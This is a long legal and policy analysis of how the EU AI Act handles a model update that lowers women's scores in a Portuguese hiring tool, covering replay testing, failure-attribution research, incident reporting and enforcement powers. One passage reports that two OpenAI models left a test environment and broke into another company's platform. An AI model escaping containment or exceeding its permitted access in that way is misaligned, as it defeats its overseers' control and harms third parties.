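In the Portuguese case, the replay would be the most useful test. The investigator would run the same CVs through the old and new versions of the model and compare the average scores of men and women. Each CV would be run many times because a model can give different answers to the same request. If women's scores fell only with the new version and nothing else had changed, the update caused the drop. The test is impossible if the US company has deleted the old version or the Portuguese firm has not kept the requests. Even if both still exist, a national authority may not be legally able to obtain them.

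Replay is harder for agents, which take many steps and use other programs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated task at 24 points and restarted it from each one. They used a fixed set of rules instead of a language model, and the simulated tools failed at random. The restarted runs always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies lacked the position of the random-number generator, and once the researchers included it, every restarted run matched the original. An investigator who had compared the restarted runs only with one another would have wrongly concluded that the replay was exact. Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on their maker's computers, in which case investigators can only compare many runs statistically.

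Swapping in another model is easier, since the investigator does not need help from the original model's developer. But the result can mislead whether or not the bias remains. If it remains, the second model may have the same fault as the first, as the research on correlated errors suggests. If it disappears, the firm's instructions may still have contributed, because they may bring out a bias in one model but not another.

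Access to a model's internals can take the search for a cause much further. Bone and colleagues used saved copies of the open Olmo models from several stages of training to trace the increase in age bias to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. That stage also improved the models' ability to choose applicants by their skills more than any other. For a closed model, only the company that made it could run the same analysis.

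### How well people and software assign blame

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 systems, each made of several AI agents. Three experts spent 84 hours in total deciding which agent had made the decisive mistake and at which step, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

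Better records make it easier to trace a failure to its source. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 220 failures and varied the information given to an automated investigator. With only the outputs of each component, the investigator identified the right component 54% of the time and the right step 17% of the time. Adding the inputs and a description of the system raised these figures to 66% and 30%, and also allowing it to re-run the system raised them to 67% and 33%. In this experiment, full records improved accuracy more than the ability to re-run the system did, which is encouraging for an authority that can demand documents but has no working copy of the tool.

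Experts themselves often disagree about what caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists marked every step they thought had contributed to each of 289 failures. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them had marked, and only one specialist had marked 56.1%. The paper concludes that a failure often has several reasonable explanations, and that earlier tests understated what automated methods can do because they accepted only one answer.

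These results do not directly show how accurate an authority would be. The automated methods used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. An authority also needs to know whether the fault lies in the model or in the application, while the experiments tested whether the methods could identify the agent or step responsible. In the automatically generated systems that Zhang and colleagues tested, every agent ran on GPT-4o, so identifying the right agent does not show whether GPT-4o or that agent's instructions caused the mistake.

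### Whether a fault belongs to one level

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the AI Act assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and a distinct role for each company. They think these assumptions may suit many conventional systems but fit agents badly. The hiring experiments suggest that the assumptions can cause problems even for a tool that only scores CVs.

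The strongest evidence comes from the second half of the experiment by Karvonen and Marks. They found the patterns inside several models that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them. With the same realistic company details as before, the bias usually fell below 1% and always stayed below 2.5%. The bias largely disappeared when the researchers edited the model, and it was also small when they left the model alone and removed the company details, so the model and the application had produced it together.

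*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides such an effect using Shapley values, a measure from game theory that averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts could be combined. Suppose that neither a tendency in the model nor the firm's instructions produce a gap alone, but together they produce a gap of 12 points. Whichever part is added second contributes all 12 points, so each part's average is six. This division is fair, but it does not establish which company should have prevented the harm.

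Which company is at fault depends partly on the rule for assigning blame, and researchers use different ones. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Chen and colleagues blame a later check if it was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. Suppose the Portuguese firm tested its tool for bias every month and missed the drop in women's scores. Under the first rule, the fault would lie in the US company's update, and under the second, in the firm's test. *ReplayRCA* (2026) gives credit for any change that would have prevented the failure, whether or not it addresses the earliest cause.

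Even a company that controls the whole system cannot always find a single cause. When Meituan investigates a failure, it examines its own model, instructions and tools and, where feasible, replays the failure while varying each one separately. Jiang and colleagues still keep a label for failures with several causes or an unknown cause.

Investigators can sometimes trace a fault to one level with reasonable confidence, especially if only the model changed and both versions still exist. In the Portuguese case, a replay could show that the women would have kept their places in the ranking without the update. It could not show whether the US company should have tested for that effect, or whether the Portuguese firm should have checked the new version before using it to rank applicants. The answers depend on each company's legal duties, and both companies may have failed to meet theirs.

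## How authorities learn of a failure and pass the case on

In the Portuguese hiring case, no authority will look for a cause until someone reports a problem to it. The applicants, the employers, the Portuguese firm and the US company can all do so, but the Act directs them to different authorities. The authority that takes up the case may then need information that only the US company holds, and may have to ask the AI Office for help getting it.

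### Reports from companies

The provider of a high-risk system must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authorities of the member states where it occurred, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. This duty has no practical effect yet. The Commission explained in slides for national delegates, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that no AI system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. Makers of hiring tools therefore have nothing to report under Article 73 until 2 December 2027.

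A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The hiring case would come under the last category. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would have companies report only those breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale".

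One of the draft's examples of a reportable incident is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender. The draft also counts indirect harm, such as when an employer considers only the applicants who passed an AI system's initial screening. But the Portuguese tool ranks women lower without excluding them, and the draft gives no number for "large scale", so the firm could argue in good faith that it has nothing to report. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an academic article, criticises the Act for being vague about when an incident is serious.

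The threshold also fits poorly with the purpose of the reports, which the Commission describes as an early warning system for harmful patterns. If companies report only harm that is already large, authorities will have few of the small cases they need to pool. The Commission justifies the threshold by saying that authorities would otherwise receive reports that need no action, which is a fair concern for an authority with a small staff.

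Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55(1)(c) to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, but Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments from July 2025, does. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant companies have signed the Code.

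| Type of incident | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days | 15 days |

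These time limits are maximums. The provider of a high-risk system must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the harm, but it may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

Roughly, an infringement is "widespread" if it harms people in at least two member states other than the provider's own, or if the same company commits it in at least three member states at once. The Portuguese tool harms people in Portugal and Spain, so the 15-day limit probably applies. If French employers had bought it too, the limit would be two days.

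The Code's reporting periods start when the model company learns that its model was involved. The US company may not learn this for a long time, because it sees requests and answers but not job interviews. If its model does not have systemic risk, it has no duty to report incidents.

A deployer, such as an employer, that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authority. The European Commission reads "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

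After reporting, the provider must investigate. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft guidance, such alterations may include software updates and changes to configuration or log files. This rule binds the Portuguese firm but not the US company, which could replace the faulty version of its model within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and might not keep a copy for investigators to test.

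The authority that receives the report has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, and notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted.

Under Article 75(1a), which the Omnibus added, providers report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of the national authorities when a high-risk system is a same-provider system or is inside a very large platform. The deadlines are the same.

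### Complaints, whistleblowers and expert alerts

A rejected applicant can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority under Article 85. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, the authority must take complaints into account and handle them under its own procedures. Article 85 sets no deadline for a reply and gives the applicant no right to a decision.

The public can complain to the AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which accepts complaints only about AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the AI Office can use its powers in response to such a complaint even before opening a formal investigation.

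The applicant can't choose the right authority unless she knows whether the company that made the hiring tool also made the model inside it. She is unlikely to know, and the employer may not know either. Even if she correctly suspects the US company's model, she can't use the form to complain about a model provider's duties under Articles 53 to 55. She can complain to a national authority about the tool, but the AI Office has no dedicated form for public complaints about models.

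The Portuguese firm can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened on 31 July 2026. The firm must sign the form, give its contact details, explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give reasons for its complaint. It receives a reference number. The Commission promises to examine the complaint confidentially and to tell the firm if it falls outside the AI Office's remit, but sets no date for an answer.

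PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, a trade press report, describes this channel as "narrow by design", covering only breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The Act's wording is broader, since Article 89(2) lets downstream providers allege "an infringement of this Regulation", according to ai-act-law.eu. Under the narrower reading, the Portuguese firm could not complain only that the model gives women lower scores, because that alone does not breach Articles 53 to 55. It would have to allege something else, for example that the US company failed to update its documentation after changing the model. It would also have to complain formally, under its own name, about a supplier it may not be able to replace.

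An engineer at the US company could use the AI Act Whistleblower Tool. The European Commission describes it as an anonymous channel for people with a professional connection to a provider or deployer. This is probably the only way the AI Office would learn of an internal test that showed the problem before release, unless the company disclosed the test itself.

The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also issue "qualified alerts" under Article 90, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.88-94*. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that the model meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. The Commission may then use its powers over models to assess the matter, but does not have to. An alert is better suited to a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks than to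 one that slightly lowers women's scores in one firm's hiring tool. The panel would have a stronger case if many hiring tools used the same model.

Authorities may first learn of a failure from something other than a formal report. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into another company's platform. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

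### Where the reports fail to meet

Under Article 75(1a), the AI Office must promptly pass the information in an incident report to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. The harm may have occurred in a different country. Suppose the US company sold its own hiring tool to Spanish employers and had its representative in Ireland. If the tool discriminated against women in Spain, the company would report to the AI Office, which would inform the Irish authority. Article 75(1a) would not require the AI Office to inform the Spanish authority, which supervises the employers. If a third party had provided the tool, it would have reported directly to the Spanish authority.

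Two other rules reduce this problem. The Spanish employers must inform their own authority if they identify the incident themselves, and the AI Office must notify the Spanish authority before it restricts or withdraws the tool in Spain. But an employer who relies on the rankings may not notice anything, and the AI Office's notice comes late in a case. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office also sends copies of its information requests to the authority where the company is based, so the Irish authority could follow the whole investigation while the Spanish one heard little.

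Information can also get lost between national authorities and the AI Office. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission should eventually hold reports from all 27 countries. That could solve the problem of each authority seeing only a few cases, but only if someone can tell which incidents involve the same model. Article 73 does not require a report to name the model or its version. The draft guidance also does not explain what the Commission will do with the reports. Its section on the Commission's role is a single unfinished line about informing other authorities and an alert system.

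In the opposite direction, a model company reports to the AI Office, and to national authorities only "as appropriate". Neither Article 55 nor Article 75 requires the AI Office to forward the report to the authorities that supervise products built on the model. Even if the US company reported the bias to the AI Office, the Portuguese authority might not hear of it.

Other EU laws split the reports further. For medical devices, and for providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights rules. Suppose the US company's update also caused errors in a medical device and an outage at a bank. The device maker would report injured patients under medical-device law, the bank would report the outage under financial law, and the Portuguese firm would report discrimination under the AI Act. All three reports could be complete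 and on time without anyone connecting them. The European Commission left much of how these laws interact to later guidance.

### How a national authority can ask for help

If a national authority has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement involving a system under the AI Office's exclusive competence, it can refer the case to the Office under Article 75(2a). Its request, which goes through the country's single point of contact, must name the company, describe the facts and identify the provisions the company may have breached. Within four months, the AI Office must either say that it intends to use its powers or explain why it does not. If it acts, it must keep the single point of contact informed of major developments and the outcome.

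The four-month limit applies to the decision whether to start an investigation, and the investigation itself has no time limit. A second, looser provision in the Omnibus, Article 75a(2), lets an authority that "has reason to suspect" an infringement ask the AI Office to assess the same kind of system. It does not prescribe what the request must contain and sets no deadline for an answer. An authority that wants an answer within four months should therefore cite Article 75(2a) and meet its stricter conditions.

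Neither provision helps with the Portuguese tool, because it is a third-party system and a national authority already supervises it. The Portuguese authority lacks information about the US company's model.

If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, Article 75(3) lets it send the AI Office a reasoned request for that information. The authority must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to obtain it. The AI Office must then supply the information without delay and within 30 days at most.

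This deadline is short, but the authority's right to information is limited. Article 75(3) applies only to high-risk systems, so an authority investigating an ordinary customer-service chatbot cannot use it. The AI Office decides what the national authority receives, because it supplies what it "considers to be relevant" to whether the high-risk system complies with the Act. It may also have to get the records from the US company first, and Article 75(3) has no rule for what happens if the company is slow. The authority is entitled to information but not to a test, and the AI Office may have no record of anyone running the CVs through both the old and new versions of the model.

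An authority that wants a model tested would need to use Article 88(2). According to the text reproduced in *EU AI Act*, an online compliance reference, authorities may ask the Commission to use its powers over models where that is "necessary and proportionate" to help them with their tasks. Those powers include evaluating a model directly. Article 88(2) applies whatever the system's risk level, so authorities have been able to use it since the Commission's powers began in August 2026.

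Article 88(2) sets no deadline and does not require the Commission to reply, give reasons for a refusal or keep the authority informed. The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not amend Article 88, and the four-month limit it added to Article 75 covers only systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence. The AI Office must therefore answer within four months if a national authority refers a case about a model company's own chatbot. If the same model causes harm in another firm's product, the national authority can ask for action against the model, but there is no deadline for an answer.

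The difference is probably an accident of how legislators approached the amendment. The Omnibus took same-provider systems away from national authorities and guaranteed them an answer as compensation. They never had power over models, so there was no loss to compensate. But they may need an answer just as much when the model is at fault, since they cannot act against its maker themselves.

If the Commission stays silent, a member state can formally call on it to act under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and can go to court if the Commission has not stated its position within two months. The case would be hard to win, because the court would have to find that the Commission had a duty to act, and Article 88(2) seems to let it choose whether to do so.

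The Act also provides for joint evaluations with the AI Office under Article 75(2), but only of general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for a high-risk purpose. The Portuguese tool does one job, so it would probably not qualify. If a system does qualify, the national authorities must also inform their counterparts in other countries, which would help reveal a fault that affects several countries. The provision sets no deadline and does not specify who leads the evaluation.

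### The hiring case on a calendar

Suppose the US company updates its model on 1 March 2028 and a woman in Lisbon complains to the Portuguese authority on 3 April. The table shows how her complaint would proceed under current law. In the best case, everyone cooperates and answers by the last permitted day. In the stalled case, people make cautious but defensible choices. The dates are invented, except where the law or the Code fixes the interval between them.

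| Step | Time limit or choice | Best case | Stalled case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant complains (Article 85) | Her choice | 3 April 2028 | 3 April 2028 |
| The authority contacts the Portuguese firm | No limit; the authority sets its priorities | 10 April | 3 July |
| The firm reports a serious incident (Article 73) | 15 days after it becomes aware, but the firm first judges whether the incident is serious | 25 April | The firm sees no serious incident |
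| The authority takes measures and notifies the Commission (Article 73) | 7 days for measures; notification immediately | 2 May | No report, so neither duty arises |
| The firm asks the US company for an explanation | 14 days under the Code of Practice, if the company has signed it | Partial answer on 16 May | The company refuses, citing trade secrets |
| The authority asks the AI Office for model information (Article 75(3)) | No limit; the authority must have made all appropriate efforts first | 16 May | 2 October |
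| The AI Office supplies information | 30 days; the AI Office decides what is relevant | 15 June, with tests of both versions | 1 November, with general documentation only |
| The authority asks the Commission to use its powers over the model (Article 88(2)) | No limit; the authority's choice | Not needed | 15 November |
| The Commission decides whether to act | No limit; the Commission's choice | Not needed | No decision by 3 April 2029 |

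In the best case, the Portuguese authority has useful evidence after 73 days. Statutory limits cover 52 of those days, and the Code's 14-day commitment covers another 14. This also assumes that the US company happens to have compared the two versions of its model and kept the results.

In the stalled case, getting an inadequate answer from the AI Office takes 212 days, and only the last 30 are subject to a statutory limit. A year after the complaint, no authority has missed a legal deadline. Each delay also has an ordinary explanation. One complaint is weak evidence of discrimination, the firm can point to the vague definition of a serious incident, and the AI Office prefers to start with informal technical dialogues when it has concerns about a model.

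If the US company in the stalled case had sold the hiring tool itself, the Portuguese authority could have sent a request under Article 75(2a) on 15 November, and the AI Office would have had to respond by 15 March 2029. The Office might still have refused to act, but it would have had to explain why.

Evidence can also be lost during the delay. Article 19 of the Act requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control from a high-risk system for at least six months. The Portuguese firm could therefore lawfully delete its early March 2028 logs that September, weeks before the authority turns to the AI Office in the stalled case. The authority could prevent this by telling the firm at first contact to preserve the logs. It has no comparable power over the old version of the model, which the US company holds.

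### What an authority can get without the AI Office

This picture of a stalled case may be too pessimistic, because a national authority has strong powers of its own. Under Article 74(12), providers of high-risk systems must give it full access to their documentation and the data sets they used to develop the system, through an API if necessary. Under Article 74(13), it can also obtain the system's source code if it makes a reasoned request, shows that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and has either exhausted tests based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient.

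With these powers, the Portuguese authority could run matching male and female CVs through the tool and measure the difference in scores. It could find that the tool performed badly without knowing why women scored lower. The firm is responsible for its product, including the parts it buys from others, and the authority could require it to fix the problem or stop selling the tool. Authorities may be able to resolve many cases this way without the AI Office.

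Those powers are less useful when the authority needs to find the cause, for example because the firm cannot fix the fault or because other tools may share it. The firm's data sets do not include the US company's training data, which the firm never had. The firm's source code shows how the tool sends a CV to the model and uses the score, but not how the model arrives at that score.

Two documentation duties could fill part of this gap. Article 53(1)(b), which already applies, requires model providers to give downstream providers up-to-date information that helps them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and comply with their own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the types of input and output, instructions for building the model into a product and information about the training data. It does not include bias test results or a record of what changed in each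 update. A downstream provider could argue that a new bias against women is a limitation it needs to know about, but the model provider can protect its trade secrets.

The written agreement that Article 25(4) requires must enable the provider of a high-risk system "to fully comply" with the Act. Compliance includes investigating serious incidents, so the Portuguese firm has a good argument that the agreement must cover help with those investigations. The firm could ask for advance notice of updates, time to stay on the old version, and continued access to both versions for testing. It could then replay the CVs itself and give the authority the results within days.

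But Article 25(4) does not list any of these terms, and a small firm that buys access on a large company's standard conditions may not get them. The possibility of a fine for breaching Article 25(4) gives both sides a reason to sign an agreement, though not necessarily one that includes these terms. The duty will apply to tools like this one only from December 2027.

An employer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a ranking tool becomes a provider. Under the amended Article 25(2), the chatbot's original provider must then give the employer technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless that provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. A company can do that with one sentence in its terms of use. An employer that ignores that sentence takes on a provider's duties without any right under Article 25(2)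 to the information it needs to meet them, and its national authority would be more likely to need the AI Office's help.

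## What each authority can order, and whether it reaches the cause

Suppose a replay of the CVs shows the Portuguese authority that the US company's update lowered women's scores. The authority can order the Portuguese firm to fix its hiring tool or stop selling it, but it cannot order the US company to fix the model. The AI Office has power over the US company, but it may have no legal ground to use that power against a model whose only fault is bias.

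### Orders against an application

A national authority must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days.

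The Portuguese firm could meet that deadline by going back to the old version of the model if the US company still offers it, switching to another company's model, rewriting its instructions or taking the tool off sale. Whichever it chooses, it must correct every copy it has supplied in the EU, so a Portuguese order would help applicants in Spain too.

If the firm does nothing, the Portuguese authority must itself restrict or withdraw the tool, but only in Portugal. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must restrict the tool in their own countries.

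If another authority objects, or the Commission thinks the measure is contrary to EU law, the Commission must settle the matter within six months of the original notification, according to its *Article 81* page. If it approves the measure, every member state must restrict the tool; otherwise, Portugal must withdraw the measure. For prohibited practices, the limits are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision.

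If the Portuguese authority sent its notification on 10 July 2028 and no one objected, the measure would count as justified on 10 October. If there were an objection, the Commission would have until 10 January 2029 to decide whether the measure was justified. In the meantime, Spanish employers could keep using the tool unless the Spanish authority took its own measures.

The notification must describe the system's origin and supply chain, so the other 26 countries could learn from it which model the system uses. The authority must also indicate why the system breaks the rules, choosing from four reasons that do not include a fault in the underlying model: a prohibited practice, a failure to meet the high-risk requirements, a flaw in the technical standards or a breach of the transparency rules.

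A tool can also do harm when its provider has followed every rule. The Portuguese firm might have tested for bias every month, as its procedures required, and the US company might have updated the model the day after a test. Under Article 82, the authority can still require the firm to remove the risk, after consulting, for example, the national equality body. The European Commission then reviews the measure, but its *Article 82* page gives no deadline for the decision.

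These powers do not cover every application. Article 82 applies only to high-risk systems. Recital 157, reproduced by Springlex, describes the Article 79 procedure as covering high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that break the transparency rules. A customer-service chatbot that gives women worse advice would normally be none of these.

National authorities can also impose fines. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information, according to Sorena's compliance guide, *EU AI Act Enforcement*. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. If the Portuguese firm had a turnover of €5 million, it could be fined at most €150,000 for breaching the high-risk rules. The Omnibus extended the lower limit to somewhat larger companies (small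 mid-caps), except for prohibited practices.

### Orders against a model

The AI Office can demand a model's documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page.

It can also test the model, through an API or with access to the source code, but only for two purposes. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists these as checking the provider's compliance when documents are not enough, and investigating systemic risks in models classified as posing them. Helping a national authority find the cause of a fault is not on the list, so if the Portuguese authority wanted the model tested, it would have to link its request to one of the two purposes, for example by arguing that the company's documentation wrongly described the model's limitations.

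The Commission can then request three kinds of measure, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties of model providers and the duty of non-EU providers to appoint a representative
- mitigation, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

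The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores one can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (the European Commission's *Article 101* page).

The AI Office has different powers over the AI systems in its exclusive competence. Under Article 75a, it can do what a national market surveillance authority can do, including ordering corrections and recalls. It can also inspect premises and order a company to keep data and documents. If the US company sold the hiring tool itself, the AI Office could use such an order to protect the evidence from the update, perhaps including the old version of the model.

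The Omnibus also lets the AI Office accept a company's commitments and make them binding. If the company breaks them or defies an order, the AI Office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily turnover, on the most natural reading of Article 75c. A company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion would owe at most €500,000 a day. For models, Article 101 mentions periodic penalties in its rules for setting the amount, but it authorises only fines.

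When one company provides both the model and the hiring tool, the company that receives the order can also change the model. But the order would require it to make the tool comply, which it could do by changing the tool's instructions. Other companies' products that use the model would benefit only if it chose to repair the model.

### Why a harmful model may break no rule

The argument that the Act has a remedy gap for third-party systems runs as follows:

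1. A national authority's order binds the companies that make or use an application, and does not require the model's provider to change the model.
2. The AI Office can require changes to a model only if its provider has broken a duty that applies to models, or if the model poses a systemic risk.
3. Providers of models without systemic risk mainly have duties about documentation and copyright.
4. A biased or unreliable model can therefore do harm in many countries, through many companies' products, without any authority having the power to order its repair.

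A model provider must draw up technical documentation, including its evaluation results, and give it to national authorities on request, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. But if the US company refused, only the Commission could enforce that duty.

A national authority could probably go further under Article 25(4), because the duty to sign a written agreement is outside the chapter on models and therefore outside the Commission's exclusive power. So the Portuguese authority might be able to fine the US company for refusing to sign one. An agreement would help the Portuguese firm get information and technical access, but it would not oblige the US company to remove the bias.

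The claim about the AI Office's powers is easier to dispute. The Act's only condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model is that the measure must be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, Article 93(1)(c) would let the Commission ask the US company to stop supplying its model for hiring tools until it removed the bias, even if the company had broken no rule.

A court would probably read the clause more narrowly. The Commission needs serious evidence of a systemic risk before it can ask for mitigation, so it would be odd if it could take the same model off the market without such evidence. The Act also gives the Commission these powers to enforce the chapter on models, which contains no general duty to make a model fair or reliable. Still, the Commission has a textual argument for the wider reading, and the Court of Justice would have to decide.

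The text supports the third step well. Article 53 mainly requires documentation for authorities and downstream providers, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. Makers of free and open-source models without systemic risk do not have to provide the documentation. If the US company's documentation failed to mention the drop in women's scores, the AI Office could require a correction. But the company could meet this duty by accurately warning about the bias, without changing the model.

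The Omnibus's preamble suggests that legislators meant such faults to be dealt with in the application. Recital 37 lists bias and "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the requirements for high-risk systems address. The Omnibus also lets model providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it does not require them to do so.

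The conclusion therefore holds for a model without systemic risk, unless the Commission can use Article 93(1)(c) when the Act has not been breached. The Act explicitly allows national authorities to act on a harmful application that complies with it, but gives the Commission no equally clear power over a harmful model that complies.

### What the orders would change in the hiring case

The table below shows the main orders available in the Portuguese case and their effects on other hiring tools that use the same model.

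| Order | Effect on the Portuguese tool | Effect on other tools using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese authority orders a correction (Article 79 or 82) | The firm must fix it throughout the EU | None |
| Portuguese authority orders a withdrawal (Article 79) | The firm must stop selling it | None |
| National authority fines the US company for refusing a written agreement (Article 25(4)) | The firm may get information and access for testing | Little, because each maker needs its own agreement |
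| AI Office requires accurate documentation (Article 93(1)(a)) | The firm learns about the bias | Their makers learn about it too, but scores stay the same until they act |
| AI Office requires mitigation (Article 93(1)(b)), if it shows a systemic risk | The bias falls when the US company changes the model | The bias should fall there too |
| AI Office restricts the model (Article 93(1)(c)), if it has legal grounds | The firm must use another model or stop selling | Their makers must do the same |

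Only mitigation or a restriction would act on the model itself, and the AI Office might struggle to justify either. The Portuguese authority can most easily justify orders that would protect people from a single tool.

Suppose 40 other companies sell hiring tools built on the same model. After the Portuguese order, all 40 tools could still rank women lower. Other authorities could use the supply-chain details in a Portuguese notification to look for those tools, but they would have to test each one. Some might show no bias because their instructions or filters were different. The authorities would need up to 40 orders to deal with a fault that the US company might be able to remove with one update.

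### Whether commercial pressure is enough

An order against an application can still influence the company that made the model. If authorities withdraw enough products, the US company loses sales and may repair the model to keep its remaining customers. OpenAI rolled back its faulty GPT-4o update within days, without a regulator's order. But that fault was obvious in OpenAI's own product, whereas a small drop in women's scores in other companies' hiring tools might attract little attention.

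The pressure also depends on how easily customers can leave. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) use a mathematical model in which an AI vendor decides how much to spend on preventing harm and a customer decides how closely to monitor the product. When switching is expensive, evidence of a fault is less useful to the customer, so the customer monitors less. The vendor then faces less risk of a penalty and does less to prevent harm.

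In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the probability of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor reduces it to 37%. Lower switching costs bring it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. They chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so the percentages are not estimates for real companies. The direction of the result is plausible for the Portuguese firm, which might have to rewrite and retest its whole tool to change models. A large customer with several suppliers would have more influence.

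### Whether the application's maker should carry the duty

A defender of the Act could reply that there is no gap to close. The Portuguese firm chose the model, decided to use it for hiring and earns money from the tool. It also knows the instructions and the type of job, which the US company may not. These details can bring out a bias that simpler tests miss, so the Portuguese firm is better placed to find it than the US company, whose model has thousands of uses.

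This is a good reason to make the firm responsible for its tool, and the affected women can still be protected, because the authority can take the tool off the market if nothing else works. The reply is weaker as an argument against any duty on the model company, because the firm may be unable to make the best repair. A firm that uses a model through an API normally cannot edit the model's internals, which is the repair that worked for Karvonen and Marks. The firm can switch to another model, but that one may have the same fault.

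Gardhouse and colleagues describe a related "many hands" problem in the supply of AI agents, where responsibility is spread across several companies and disclosure duties do not adequately address this. Even if the US company in the hiring case fully disclosed the bias, each of its customers would still have to find a way around it.

### Whether bias could count as a systemic risk

The remedy gap would be smaller if the European Commission could treat widespread discrimination as a systemic risk. The most capable models already have extra duties for systemic risk, and the Commission can designate others. The Commission says its criteria include a model's capabilities, number of users and access to tools. A model behind hundreds of hiring tools might qualify even if it was not among the most capable.

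Classifying the model would not be enough, because the bias itself would also have to be a systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through other products. The definition covers harm to fundamental rights, which a biased model can spread. But it is hard to argue that gender bias is specific to high-impact capabilities, since Gao and colleagues found it in an old OpenAI model and not in a recent one.

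Signatories to the Code of Practice must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A company could decide that large-scale discrimination in hiring is one of these risks and commit to reducing it.

But the Code cannot change the Act's definition. If the provider of a systemic-risk model does not follow the Code, it must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means (Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*). The argument for treating bias as a systemic risk would be strongest if much of the hiring market relied on one very capable model and authorities found the same pattern in many countries. A slight drop in women's scores in one Portuguese tool would almost certainly not be enough.

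### Whether product liability reaches the model company

Injured people can sue a company even if no regulator can order it to change its product. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defective component makes a product defective, the injured person can claim against both the component's maker and the product's manufacturer without proving negligence. A model that a product uses through an API could count as a component, because the directive also covers intangible items and connected digital services.

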